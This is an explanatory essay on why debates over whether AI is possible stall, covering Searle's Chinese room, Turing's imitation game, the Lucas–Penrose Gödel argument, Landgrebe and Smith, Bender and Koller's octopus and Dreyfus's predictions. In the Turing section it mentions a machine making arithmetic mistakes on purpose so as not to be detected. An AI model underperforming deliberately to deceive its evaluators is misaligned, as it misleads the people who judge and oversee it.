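# Why the debate over whether AI is possible keeps stalling

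## What it means to say that AI is impossible

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that people do by thinking, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or planning a journey. The term also refers to the resulting machines. For most of the field's history, each program did one job. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage will continue, now do many. This has revived an old argument about the limits of what machines can do.

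Two habits stall the debate over whether AI is possible. Some people claim that machine intelligence is impossible, often without specifying what they rule out or why. And once a machine masters a task, many people stop regarding the task as a sign of intelligence, a tendency called the AI effect. To say that AI is impossible is to claim that some class of machines can never have some capability, not just that machines lack it now or will get it late.

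### Having a mind and performing like one

The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things. He had no objection to weak AI, the view that computers are powerful tools for studying the mind.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine's ability to match people across the full range of cognitive tasks. The computer scientist William Rapaport, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), contrasts it with narrow AI, such as a chess program that cannot solve algebra problems. The definition is disputed. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, hold that the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar settings and accuse others of weakening it. A superintelligence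 would greatly exceed the best people in nearly every cognitive domain, so anyone who rules out AGI also rules out superintelligence, though one can accept AGI and still doubt superintelligence.

Many people use "strong AI" loosely as a synonym for AGI, and this causes real trouble, because a machine could have the performance without the mind. Searle's own example, the Chinese room, is a man who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols so well that his written answers pass for a native speaker's, although he understands no Chinese. Searle is denying strong AI. He has no argument that computers will fail to match human work, and people who cite him for that have picked the wrong philosopher. He even answers "Could a machine think?" with a yes, since he counts brains as machines, and he allows that a man-made machine might think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. What he denies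 is that running a program could ever be enough by itself. A computer simulation of a rainstorm, he points out, leaves nobody drenched. (Rapaport thinks that cognition is unlike rain in this respect, and that an imitation of an information process can sometimes be the real thing.)

The confusion persists. A commentary in *Nature* in early 2026 argued that LLMs already have general intelligence, meaning enough breadth and depth of cognitive abilities. Salvaggio (2026) objected in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, and described intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible. He and the commentators could agree on the result of every test of an LLM and still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

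Some writers doubt that having a mind can be separated so cleanly from performance. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligence would kill everyone and who treat whether a chess program "wants" to win as a question about what the word means. The essay argues that whether a machine really wants anything affects what one should predict it will do. If that is right, a machine's lack of a mind should show up somewhere in its behaviour, where one can look for it.

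### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), thirty years before Searle, Alan Turing tried to get rid of the question about minds altogether. He begins with "Can machines think?" but almost at once replaces it with a game, because settling it by the ordinary meaning of the words would mean taking an opinion poll.

Turing's game has three players. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is the man. The interrogator may ask either of them anything, and they type their answers to hide their voices. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaces the man with a machine, which does well if the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Later, Turing has a man play opposite the machine, which is closer to the version most people now have in mind, where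 a judge has to tell a person from a computer.

Typed questions let the interrogator test almost any intellectual skill without looks or strength affecting the result. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum, 34957 plus 70764. The sample answer to the sum comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred. Turing does not mention the error, but he says later that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

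Turing admits only digital computers to the imitation game. This is less restrictive than it looks, because a digital computer with enough memory and speed can, given the right program, mimic any machine that moves between separate, definite states. He asks whether any imaginable digital computer would do well in the game, not just those that existed in 1950, so his question is about possibility. He guessed that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of around a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. He offered these figures as a forecast, though writers sometimes treat them as a pass mark.

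A machine might think in a way quite unlike ours and so lose the imitation game. Turing calls this objection very strong, and answers only that it doesn't matter if a machine does play well. Success is therefore evidence that a machine thinks, but failure shows rather little. Another objection, later made by Searle, is that something with no mind might give good answers. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had raised it in 1949, when he demanded that a machine write a sonnet because of emotions it actually felt. Turing replied that nobody can check this in other people either, and that we get by on a "polite convention that everyone thinks". Someone who refuses to extend that convention to machines can accept every result of the imitation game and still deny that machines think.

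### Five strengths of "cannot"

"AI is impossible" can mean at least five things, from strongest to weakest: AI contradicts logic or mathematics, the laws of physics forbid it, it is intractable, current methods will not achieve it, or it is a long way off. Each claim implies the weaker ones after it, but not the stronger ones before it. If physics forbids such a machine, for example, it will not arrive by 2040. Most of the bad arguments in this area try to infer a stronger claim from a weaker one.

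The crudest logical argument that AI is impossible relies on a definition. As Rapaport recounts, "thinking machine" once sounded like a contradiction in terms because people understood machines to be unthinking. This settles only what a word means. The philosopher J. R. Lucas made a serious attempt at a logical proof in 1961. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), which rejects his argument, quotes its core claim that any consistent machine capable of simple arithmetic will be unable to produce some formula as true, though we can see that it is true. Lucas concluded that minds are essentially different from machines.

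The perpetual motion machine is the standard comparison for the claim that physics rules out AI, and Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith use it themselves. In the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), they argue that human intelligence comes from a kind of complex system that mathematics cannot model well enough for a computer to reproduce. They apply this to every machine that anyone could engineer, including artificial organisms. Rapaport counters by citing two AGI researchers, Pennachin and Goertzel, who point out that well-established laws rule out perpetual motion while no known science rules out AGI. It is hard to find anyone who holds that physics alone makes AI impossible.

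It is hard to tell which kind of impossibility Landgrebe and Smith are claiming. They present it as logical. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* quotes them as saying that a solution cannot be found "for a priori reasons of mathematics", and *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restates the case and denies that it is about speed or hardware. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, reads them as holding that coping with the world is computationally intractable, or perhaps not computable at all. Rapaport separates a logical "cannot" (no mathematical method could ever model such systems) from an epistemic one (we know of no such method now), and says that they assert the first and support it with the second. He has a point, since they offer no proof like the one for the halting problem, which establishes that no program can determine, for every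 program, whether it will ever finish.

A problem is intractable if it is solvable in principle but the time or memory needed grows too fast for any realistic computer. Suppose you look for the shortest round trip through some cities by checking every route. Ten cities give 181,440 routes, and twenty give about 61 quadrillion. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues claim to have proved that learning a human-like system from data is intractable. Such a theorem would not rule out building one in other ways. It would also apply to the problem in general, so some cases might still be solvable, and Rapaport notes that people can still solve some versions of the route problem.

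Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, doubt that LLMs lead to human-level intelligence. Neither makes the much broader claim that AI is impossible, although people who do make it like to quote them. In an October 2025 lecture that R&D World reported, Marcus described LLMs as flawed imitators and said that the gains from more data and computing power are an observed trend that can run out, not a law of nature. He wants hybrid systems with specialised parts. Unlike a theorem, these doubts can become outdated, because Marcus was pointing to the failures of particular models and the models keep changing.

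People at the weak end expect AGI to arrive late. Many of the experts who answer surveys are in this group, and by giving a date they grant that AGI is possible. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects sceptics who put superintelligence hundreds or even thousands of years away. It aims to refute them, so it isn't a neutral catalogue, but it does treat "far off", "no path from current tools" and "impossible" as separate claims. Many writers conflate them. *No, Artificial General Intelligence is Not Coming* (Sammons, 2026) flatly denies in its title that AGI will arrive, but its summary says that AGI "isn't happening any time soon, if ever". The first half of that is a forecast one could bet on, while "if ever" needs a completely different kind of argument.

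### How two people miss each other

An argument between two colleagues, Ruth and Daniel, might go like this. Ruth, who has been reading Landgrebe and Smith, says that a computer can never equal human intelligence. Daniel says that the assistant on his laptop now writes software it could not have written a year ago. Ruth replies, correctly, that more software does not refute mathematics, and adds that his assistant still makes mistakes no child would make. Daniel says that next year's assistant will make fewer, which may well be true, and both of them think they have won the argument.

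Ruth's claim is about mathematics, but the silly mistakes are evidence about current methods and would occur whether or not her mathematics was sound. Daniel's example of an improving assistant is a good reply to the silly mistakes, but it doesn't address the mathematics unless her argument implied that no program could ever write such software. He never asked which tasks her argument rules out, which would have given them a specific claim to disagree about.

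### Five questions for any impossibility claim

1. Which capability does it concern? Understanding a story, doing any job a person can do and outdoing the best people at nearly everything are different things, and an argument against one may not touch the others. Turing collected a list of things that people said no machine would ever do, among them being kind, enjoying strawberries and cream and doing something really new. He observed that they usually gave no support for any of it.

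2. Which machines? The claim might cover LLMs, or everything that learns from data, or every program on a digital computer, or anything that anyone could build. Searle's target is programs as such, so an artificial brain with the right chemistry escapes him.

3. How strong is the "cannot"? The wording often gives it away. Rapaport catches Landgrebe and Smith writing that complex systems do not fit "any known type of mathematical model", and the word "known" turns a statement about what is possible into one about what people have found so far.

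4. Would the argument also rule out brains, or systems that already exist? If it would, it proves too much. Landgrebe and Smith hold that a machine standing in for people on complex tasks could not get by on inexact predictions. Rapaport asks whether people in the same circumstances make exact ones. There is an answer on offer, which Simon sets out in order to dispute it: brains cope by coupling physically with their surroundings, without computing a model of them. A defender of the argument needs some answer of this kind, because people plainly do cope.

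5. What observation would count against it? A forecast fails when the date goes by. A claim about current methods fails when one of those methods does the job. Observation cannot overturn a theorem, but it can show that a theorem does not describe the machines in front of us. Smith, in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), says that getting past the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of the calculus. That does name something that would change his mind, though it is a discovery for mathematicians to make and nothing that a machine's performance would reveal. In Searle's case no behaviour could count, by design. This is acceptable in a claim about minds, and it makes the claim useless for predicting what machines will do.

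## The Gödel argument and the Chinese room

J. R. Lucas's argument is the closest this debate has to a mathematical proof that minds are not machines. It rests on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Nobody disputes the theorem, only its application to people. People often cite Lucas's argument together with Searle's Chinese room, but Searle's argument uses no mathematics and has a different target.

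### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a computer could check any proof in it. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In his first incompleteness theorem, Gödel proved that if a formal system F is consistent and can handle simple arithmetic (whole numbers with addition and multiplication), then there is a true statement about whole numbers that F cannot prove. He also showed how to construct such a statement, usually called G.

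1. Give every formula a code number. One way is to number the symbols and use those numbers as powers of successive primes. If "0" is symbol 1 and "=" is symbol 2, the formula 0 = 0 becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹, which is 90. A proof is a list of formulas, so it can have a code number too.

2. Checking a proof is mechanical. So "y is the code of a proof in F of the formula with code x" comes down to a calculation with numbers, and F can express it. F can therefore also express "no number is the code of a proof of formula x", which means that formula x is unprovable in F.

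3. Take the formula D, which has a blank in it: "Write the number __ into the blank of the formula that has that number as its code, and the result is unprovable in F." D has a code of its own, d. Write d into D's blank, and you have G. The formula that G describes as unprovable is the one you get by writing d into D's blank, which is G itself.

Suppose F proved G. That proof would have a code number, and F could check by arithmetic that the number encodes a proof of G, so F would also prove that G is provable. This contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G. Since G is the statement that F cannot prove G, G is then true.

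The logician Solomon Feferman sets out the exact conditions in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*. Showing that F also cannot prove the negation of G takes a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, but the argument about minds doesn't depend on that half of the theorem.

### Lucas's game

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, goes from the theorem to the mind roughly like this:

1. Any machine that follows definite rules corresponds to a formal system F. The arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of F.
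2. If F is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, F cannot prove its own G.
3. A person can see that this G is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot, and the person is not that machine.
5. The same goes for every other machine, so no machine is a complete model of a mind.

Lucas treats this as a game against a mechanist, someone who thinks the mind is a machine. The mechanist has to name a particular machine, and Lucas responds with that machine's G. The mechanist can add G to the axioms, but this makes a new machine with a new G. Even a machine that keeps adding such sentences forever does so by some finite rule, so it has a G too.

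Building G is routine work that a machine could do, which is an obvious objection to the argument. In 1986 the computer scientist Natarajan Shankar had a computer check a complete formal proof of Gödel's theorem. But a consistent machine cannot prove its own G. Turing anticipated the Gödel argument in 1950 and replied that people often give wrong answers too, and that a person who beats one machine has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas answers that he is claiming only that minds are different from machines, not that they are better. He admits that the question the machine cannot answer is niggling, even trivial, but says a single difference is enough to show that two things are not the same.

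The premise that a machine corresponds to a formal system depends on what counts as a machine. Lucas allows random choices, as long as the machine chooses only among permitted steps. He also considers a machine that gets its own Gödel question right and is so complex that nobody could predict it from its parts, even in principle. He doesn't rule out such a thing, but says that it would not be a machine "within the meaning of the act", and that whoever built it out of valves and relays would have created a mind. This exception doesn't cover LLMs, because a program's steps determine what it does, however large it grows. Still, the exception comes at the end of Lucas's paper, and citing him to show that artificial minds are impossible overlooks it.

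### Knowing that you are consistent

The weak point is the claim that a person can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. But if F is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, according to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So the person can know something the machine cannot prove only if the person knows that F is consistent.

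Most people will grant this for the ordinary axioms of arithmetic. But if the person is a machine, F has to contain everything that person could ever accept as proved. To see that its G is true, the person would have to know that their own mathematical reasoning will never lead to a contradiction, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that.

Even very good logicians misjudge the consistency of much smaller systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that he took to be basic truths of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that they led to a contradiction. Anyone who had built G for Frege's system a year earlier and declared it true because the axioms seemed plainly sound would have been wrong. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own G, and G is false if the system can prove it.

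The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the logical point early on. According to *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect that Lucas first read to a conference in 1990 (Lucas, 2003), Putnam accepted that people can see that G follows from the consistency of F, but denied that, whenever F is consistent, people can see that G is true.

Lucas has an ingenious reply. He says the mechanist must vouch for the machine, so we can ask the mechanist whether the machine would ever assert its own G. If it would, it is inconsistent, and nobody should take it for a mind. If it wouldn't, there is at least one statement it cannot prove, so it is consistent and G is true. This works against a mechanist who knows the answer. But then the deciding information comes from the mechanist, not from any special power of the human mind, and a second machine could use it in the same way. Lucas says a mechanist who doesn't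 know the answer has not done his homework. This is a bit unfair, since no general method can tell whether a program will ever produce a given sentence.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested that the mechanist could claim that the mind is some machine without specifying which one. Lucas calls this vacuous, because nobody could then tell whether there was a machine in the box. But one can have good reason to think that a safe has a combination without knowing what it is, and someone might believe on ordinary scientific evidence that the brain is a machine without knowing which one.

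Gödel was more careful than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture that Feferman quotes, he concluded that either the mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable, and he left both possibilities open.

It is also doubtful that people are consistent. Turing said in a 1947 lecture that a machine cannot be both infallible and intelligent, and people are not infallible. Lucas replies that human contradictions are slips, like a machine's malfunctions. He argues that people drop one side of a contradiction once they notice it, whereas an inconsistent machine could assert anything.

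In *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, the computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth (2019) argues that Gödel's theorem would apply to human thought only if people were infallible and reasoned purely by formal rules, and that experiments contradict both assumptions. In one kind of experiment, a third of the people asked to estimate magnitudes were off by about 30,000 per cent. Even small errors undermine the Gödel argument, because a formal system with just one contradiction among its theorems can prove everything, including 0 = 1. People contradict themselves all the time without coming to believe that 0 = 1, so they can't be working out all the consequences of a fixed set of axioms.

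Putnam (1995), in a review of Penrose's *Shadows of the mind*, adds that a program which imitates a real mathematician would have to be able to change its answers. Such programs exist, and Gödel's theorem is not about them. A simple example is a program that, when asked whether a computation will ever stop, immediately answers "never", then runs the computation and changes its answer if the computation stops. Its final answer is right for every computation, which no consistent formal system can achieve. But nobody can tell when a "never" is final. People are in much the same position about their own consistency, since they can say only that they haven't yet found a contradiction they couldn't repair.

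Lucas claimed that Gödel's results would still apply to a fallible machine that corrects itself by rules. One can build a new Gödel sentence for such a machine, but seeing that the sentence is true requires knowing that all the machine's final answers are true, which is even harder than knowing that F is consistent.

### Penrose's versions

The Oxford mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He prefers Turing's form of Gödel's theorem, which concerns computations that never stop. Suppose a procedure A examines computations and stops only if the one it is given runs for ever. The input can be chosen so that the computation A examines is A's own run on that input. If A stopped, its own run would be one that never stops, which is a contradiction. So A never stops in this case, and people who follow the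 reasoning know this, though A cannot detect it.

Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not discover truths by using an algorithm that they could know to be sound, meaning that it proves only truths. In a reply to nine critics, Penrose (1996) remarks that none of them disputed this. They didn't need to, because the mind could still be a program. Putnam imagines a program as long as the New York telephone book. It might generate exactly the rules that mathematicians can see to be correct, but be far too complicated for anyone to recognize that it does so. He says that Penrose overlooked this case, and he calls the argument a mathematical fallacy that logicians had long rejected.

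Penrose finds it very hard to believe in such an unfathomable algorithm. He says natural selection would not have produced one, because skill in advanced set theory was no use to our remote ancestors. He thinks evolution favoured a general capacity for understanding, and that this capacity must be non-computational. But evolution could just as well have favoured a general capacity that is computational, since our ancestors had no use for set theory in either case.

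He also argues that if AI researchers produced such an algorithm by training, they would know the training method, so the algorithm would not be unknowable. LLMs, which are a lot like Putnam's telephone book, are a good counterexample. Their developers know exactly how they trained them but cannot certify that the models will say only true things, and the models do say false things.

The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that *Shadows of the Mind* contains a second argument, which most readers missed and which he finds more interesting. Let F be a system that captures every method of proof available to humans, and suppose a mathematician considers whether she is F. If she is, then F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the extra statement "I am F". The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it. But she has just worked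 out that it is true using only F's methods and the assumption that she is F, so F′ should be able to prove it too. This is a contradiction, so she isn't F.

Chalmers objects that she cannot know that she is sound, because a reasoner with unlimited trust in itself runs into contradictions whether or not it is a computer. Penrose replies that the contradictions disappear if the reasoner makes claims only about whether particular computations stop. He gives an example of a system that makes only such claims, is always right, and can safely believe that it is sound. But he admits that the system is not computational. So he has shown that self-trust is safe for a mind that isn't a program, but the dispute is about whether people have such a mind.

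Critics have also applied Penrose's argument to Penrose himself. The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed the sentence "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." Everyone except Penrose can see that it is true and say so, yet nobody would conclude that Penrose has a different kind of mind. Penrose calls this a travesty of his argument and says that such sentences are too much like "This sentence is false." He is right that G is a legitimate statement about numbers and Moravec's sentence isn't. But Moravec's example still shows that it is strange to count failing to assert one sentence about yourself as a lack of understanding.

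A more serious worry is that the argument would rule out too much. Penrose thinks the brain uses an undiscovered physical process that no computer could reproduce. Yet he grants that Gödel's reasoning also applies to oracle machines, which are imaginary devices that can look up answers no program could compute. The same argument would then prove that people aren't oracle machines either, so it is unclear what sort of physics could meet his requirements.

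Feferman, like Penrose, thought it extremely implausible that the mind is a computer program, but he wrote that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen his view. He also found several technical mistakes in it. Penrose accepted most of them, though neither man thought that they decided the matter. The conclusion that survives is that if a person is a consistent program, they cannot both know which program they are and prove that the program is consistent. Someone could accept this and still expect a computer to do everything that people do.

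### Machine mathematics

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* states that "strong artificial intelligence", used loosely to mean AGI, is false if Lucas is right. Even in that sense, his argument rules out very little. Lucas says that machines may outdo people in nearly every respect. The only limit his argument implies for mathematical work is that a consistent machine will never prove its own Gödel sentence, G, and few mathematicians would notice that limit. Feferman reports that logicians have shown how to formalise most everyday mathematics in fairly weak systems, and nothing in Gödel's theorem stops a machine from finding proofs in those.

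Feferman had a different reason for doubting machines. Mathematicians find proofs through a mixture of heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, and he thought machines could not share this understanding.

Penrose also went much further than Lucas. *Shadows of the Mind* contains a long conversation between a man called Albert Imperator and an advanced robot that is slightly better at mathematics than any human. Moravec (1995) discusses the scene in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, his review of the book. Penrose meant the scene to reduce the idea of such a robot to absurdity, and wrote that he did not believe a computer could even keep up such easy, intelligent-sounding talk. He expected that a computer without real understanding would in most cases "eventually be found out" if questioned sensitively enough.

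These expectations have held up poorly. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of it. By September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set in June 2026, which cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The problems also require only a definite answer that a computer can check, so a high score doesn't prove that the model could have written out a proof.

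On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model that it has not made public. They include a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, but somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement matches what the manuscript claims. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians have not had time to referee the collection, so for now the results are OpenAI's claims about its own product.

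If even a modest share of the manuscripts hold up, and AI systems have already solved some of Paul Erdős's open problems, Feferman was wrong about what machines could find. Penrose's position is harder to refute, because he never said how long it would take for a machine's lack of understanding to show. He also argued that when a computer gives stored answers to mathematical questions, the understanding belongs to whoever supplied them. One could say something similar about an LLM that learned from millions of pages by human mathematicians. This is a fair point about textbook exercises, but it doesn't explain a correct proof that no human had found. None of this affects Lucas's argument, but only because it never implied that machines would be bad at mathematics.

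### The Chinese room

Searle was responding to programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but readers can infer that he didn't, and Schank's programs could answer questions of that kind too. Some people concluded that the programs understood the stories.

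The man in the Chinese room is Searle himself, doing such a program's job by hand with piles of Chinese writing and an English rulebook. His answers are right, but he never finds out that there was a hamburger. He later laid out the argument in premises:

1. Programs are purely formal. They handle symbols by their shape alone.
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things, such as hamburgers.
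3. Handling symbols by their shape is not enough to give them meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

Most people accept that thoughts are about things. The claim that programs are purely formal is more debatable, since a running program is a physical process with effects in the world. But the main dispute is over the claim that manipulating symbols can't give them meaning. Searle offers the Chinese room as evidence for this claim, and he responded to several replies in the original paper.

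The systems reply is that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rulebook and piles of paper does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

Defenders of the systems reply, such as the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, say that there could then be two minds in one head, and that the man would have no access to the one that speaks Chinese. Searle finds this absurd, but he needs an argument, because the man's ignorance is poor evidence that nothing in his head understands Chinese. A Chinese speaker understands the language even though no single neuron in her brain does. The job would also be enormous. GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, needs roughly 350 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word, so a man who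 did one operation a second would need about 11,000 years to produce a single one. That is a reason not to put much trust in a gut feeling about a man with a rulebook, though it doesn't refute Searle, whose argument is meant to hold however long the work takes.

The robot reply is that the symbols lack meaning because the room is cut off from the world. If the computer were put in a robot with cameras and limbs, its symbol for a hamburger would be connected to hamburgers. Searle points out that this reply gives up on strong AI by admitting that a program alone is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this, and he understands no more than before. Anyone who thinks the man was the wrong place to look for understanding in the original room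 will think the same about the robot.

According to the brain simulator reply, a program that copied every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain must understand Chinese if the speaker does. Searle responds by imagining a man who operates a system of water pipes and valves, with one connection for every synapse in the brain. The man produces answers in Chinese by opening and shutting the right valves. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand anything, because the pipes copy only the pattern of the firings and not the brain's power to produce thought. But he never explains what this power is, or how he knows that neurons have it and pipes do not. If someone replaced a speaker's neurons one at a time with devices that did the same job, her speech would not change, and Searle has no account of when she would stop understanding.

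Paul and Patricia Churchland attacked the premise in *Scientific American* in 1990. They described a man who waves a magnet in a dark room to test the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The room stays dark, so he concludes that such waves are not enough for light. He is wrong, because his waves oscillate far too slowly to be visible. The Churchlands thought that Searle had made the same mistake when he looked at a man shuffling paper and saw no understanding there. Their story shows that one can't settle whether programs understand just by looking into the room, though it doesn't show that they do.

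Searle's thought experiment only works if the room's answers are perfect, so his conclusion, even if it is correct, doesn't limit what a machine can do or how dangerous it could be.

*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* argues, partly from the Chinese room, that neural networks are "architecturally insufficient for genuine understanding" and that AGI therefore cannot emerge from them at any scale. That conclusion doesn't follow if AGI is a matter of performance rather than understanding.

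### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system that learns only from the form of language (the strings of words themselves) cannot learn what the words mean. They also took a risk that Searle avoided by predicting where such a system would go wrong.

In a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages by an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands or anything on them, but it is brilliant at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. Its small talk is convincing. But when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions after a trial, it can only reply with vague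 encouragement, because it doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is. Finally she writes that an angry bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with only some sticks. Bender and Koller said that the octopus would have nothing useful to tell her.

In an appendix, they tried the bear message on GPT-2, an LLM from 2019, and got nonsense. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly, and they argued that the sum was beyond any model that learned from text alone.

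This was a testable prediction, and it failed almost at once. By the time they presented the paper in July 2020, OpenAI had already described GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reports that GPT-3 got every two-digit addition in the test right, and about 80 per cent of the three-digit ones. Chatbots now answer the bear message with sensible advice about how to use the sticks.

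Defenders of the octopus argument often point out that current chatbots learn from more than text. Many also train on images, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running computer code. Bender and Koller did say that extra information of this kind could help a system learn meaning. This defence is reasonable for recent chatbots, but it doesn't explain the sums GPT-3 could do, because GPT-3 was trained only on text.

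Another defence is that LLMs have read many pages about bears, while the octopus had only listened to two people. On this view, models do well when their training text covers something similar and will still fail when a situation is really new. This claim can be tested, and models do sometimes fail on odd variations of familiar puzzles. But defenders have to keep looking for stranger situations, and they would find it hard to explain new mathematics produced by a model, if it holds up.

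Others say that the argument was always about meaning, not about whether a model can give good answers. Bender and her co-authors wrote in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that a model's text seems coherent because the reader supplies the meaning. That may be right, but if no answer about the bear could ever count as evidence of understanding, then the octopus argument becomes a version of Searle's Chinese room and no longer predicts anything that a model will fail to do.

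## The argument that human intelligence cannot be modelled

Like Bender and Koller, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus named tasks that machines would fail at, but he did so in the 1960s, so researchers have had much longer to check his predictions. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, recruited Dreyfus to evaluate the AI work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. He concluded that Newell and Simon had got computers to solve certain types of problem but had shown no insight into intelligence itself.

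Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared AI researchers to alchemists, who got quicksilver out of what looked like dirt and then spent hundreds of years failing to turn lead into gold. AI had early successes too. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. Three years later his group's chess program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves.

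Dreyfus thought the trouble was that a digital computer needs every fact in explicit form. Someone betting on a horse race can usually rely on the horse's age, its jockey and its past results, but occasionally it matters more that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. Nobody could list all such facts. A computer that tried to check them all would never finish, and one that ignored them would sometimes do worse than a sensible person. People manage, Dreyfus said, because they keep such possibilities at the edge of their attention without examining each one. They also sense what is essential and can leave a word or a situation ambiguous until they need to settle it.

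Dreyfus took this further in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), where he blamed a tradition going back to Plato. Plato held that people who can't state what they know as explicit instructions don't really know it, so a cook who goes by taste knows nothing about cooking. Dreyfus thought that much human skill is know-how like the cook's, and that people have it because their bodies let them master their surroundings without analysing them.

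Hubert Dreyfus's claim was narrower than the title *What Computers Can't Do* suggests. He saw no reason in principle why someone couldn't build an artificial agent with a body, if its parts were enough like a human being's. In 1965 he had granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain, but he thought it impossible in practice because nobody knew the equations and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long.

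### How Dreyfus's predictions turned out

In 1965 Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas and said how far digital computers would get in each.

| Area | Some of his examples | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Association | learning nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | programmable |
| Simple formal | noughts and crosses, draughts, simple logic | programmable |
| Complex formal | chess, go, harder mathematical proofs | programmable to a small extent |
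| Non-formal | riddles, translation in context, recognising varied and distorted patterns | out of reach |

Chess is the usual example of Dreyfus being wrong. He accepted that a computer could in principle calculate the whole game, because chess is finite. But he argued that a program which judged positions really well would go round in circles, because whether one piece is in danger depends on whether others are. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine how an algorithm would work as evidence that no algorithm could. In 1967 an MIT program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue did not run into the circularity Dreyfus described. It judged each position fairly crudely but examined about 200 million of them a second.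 Herbert Simon had predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and it took forty, so he was wrong too.

Dreyfus wrote that games like chess and go call for global intuition combined with a detailed counting out of moves. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at go in 2016, works in much this way. One part, trained on millions of positions, picks out promising moves without looking ahead, and another part counts out where they lead. Dreyfus had described the method rather well, but he didn't think a digital computer could supply the intuition.

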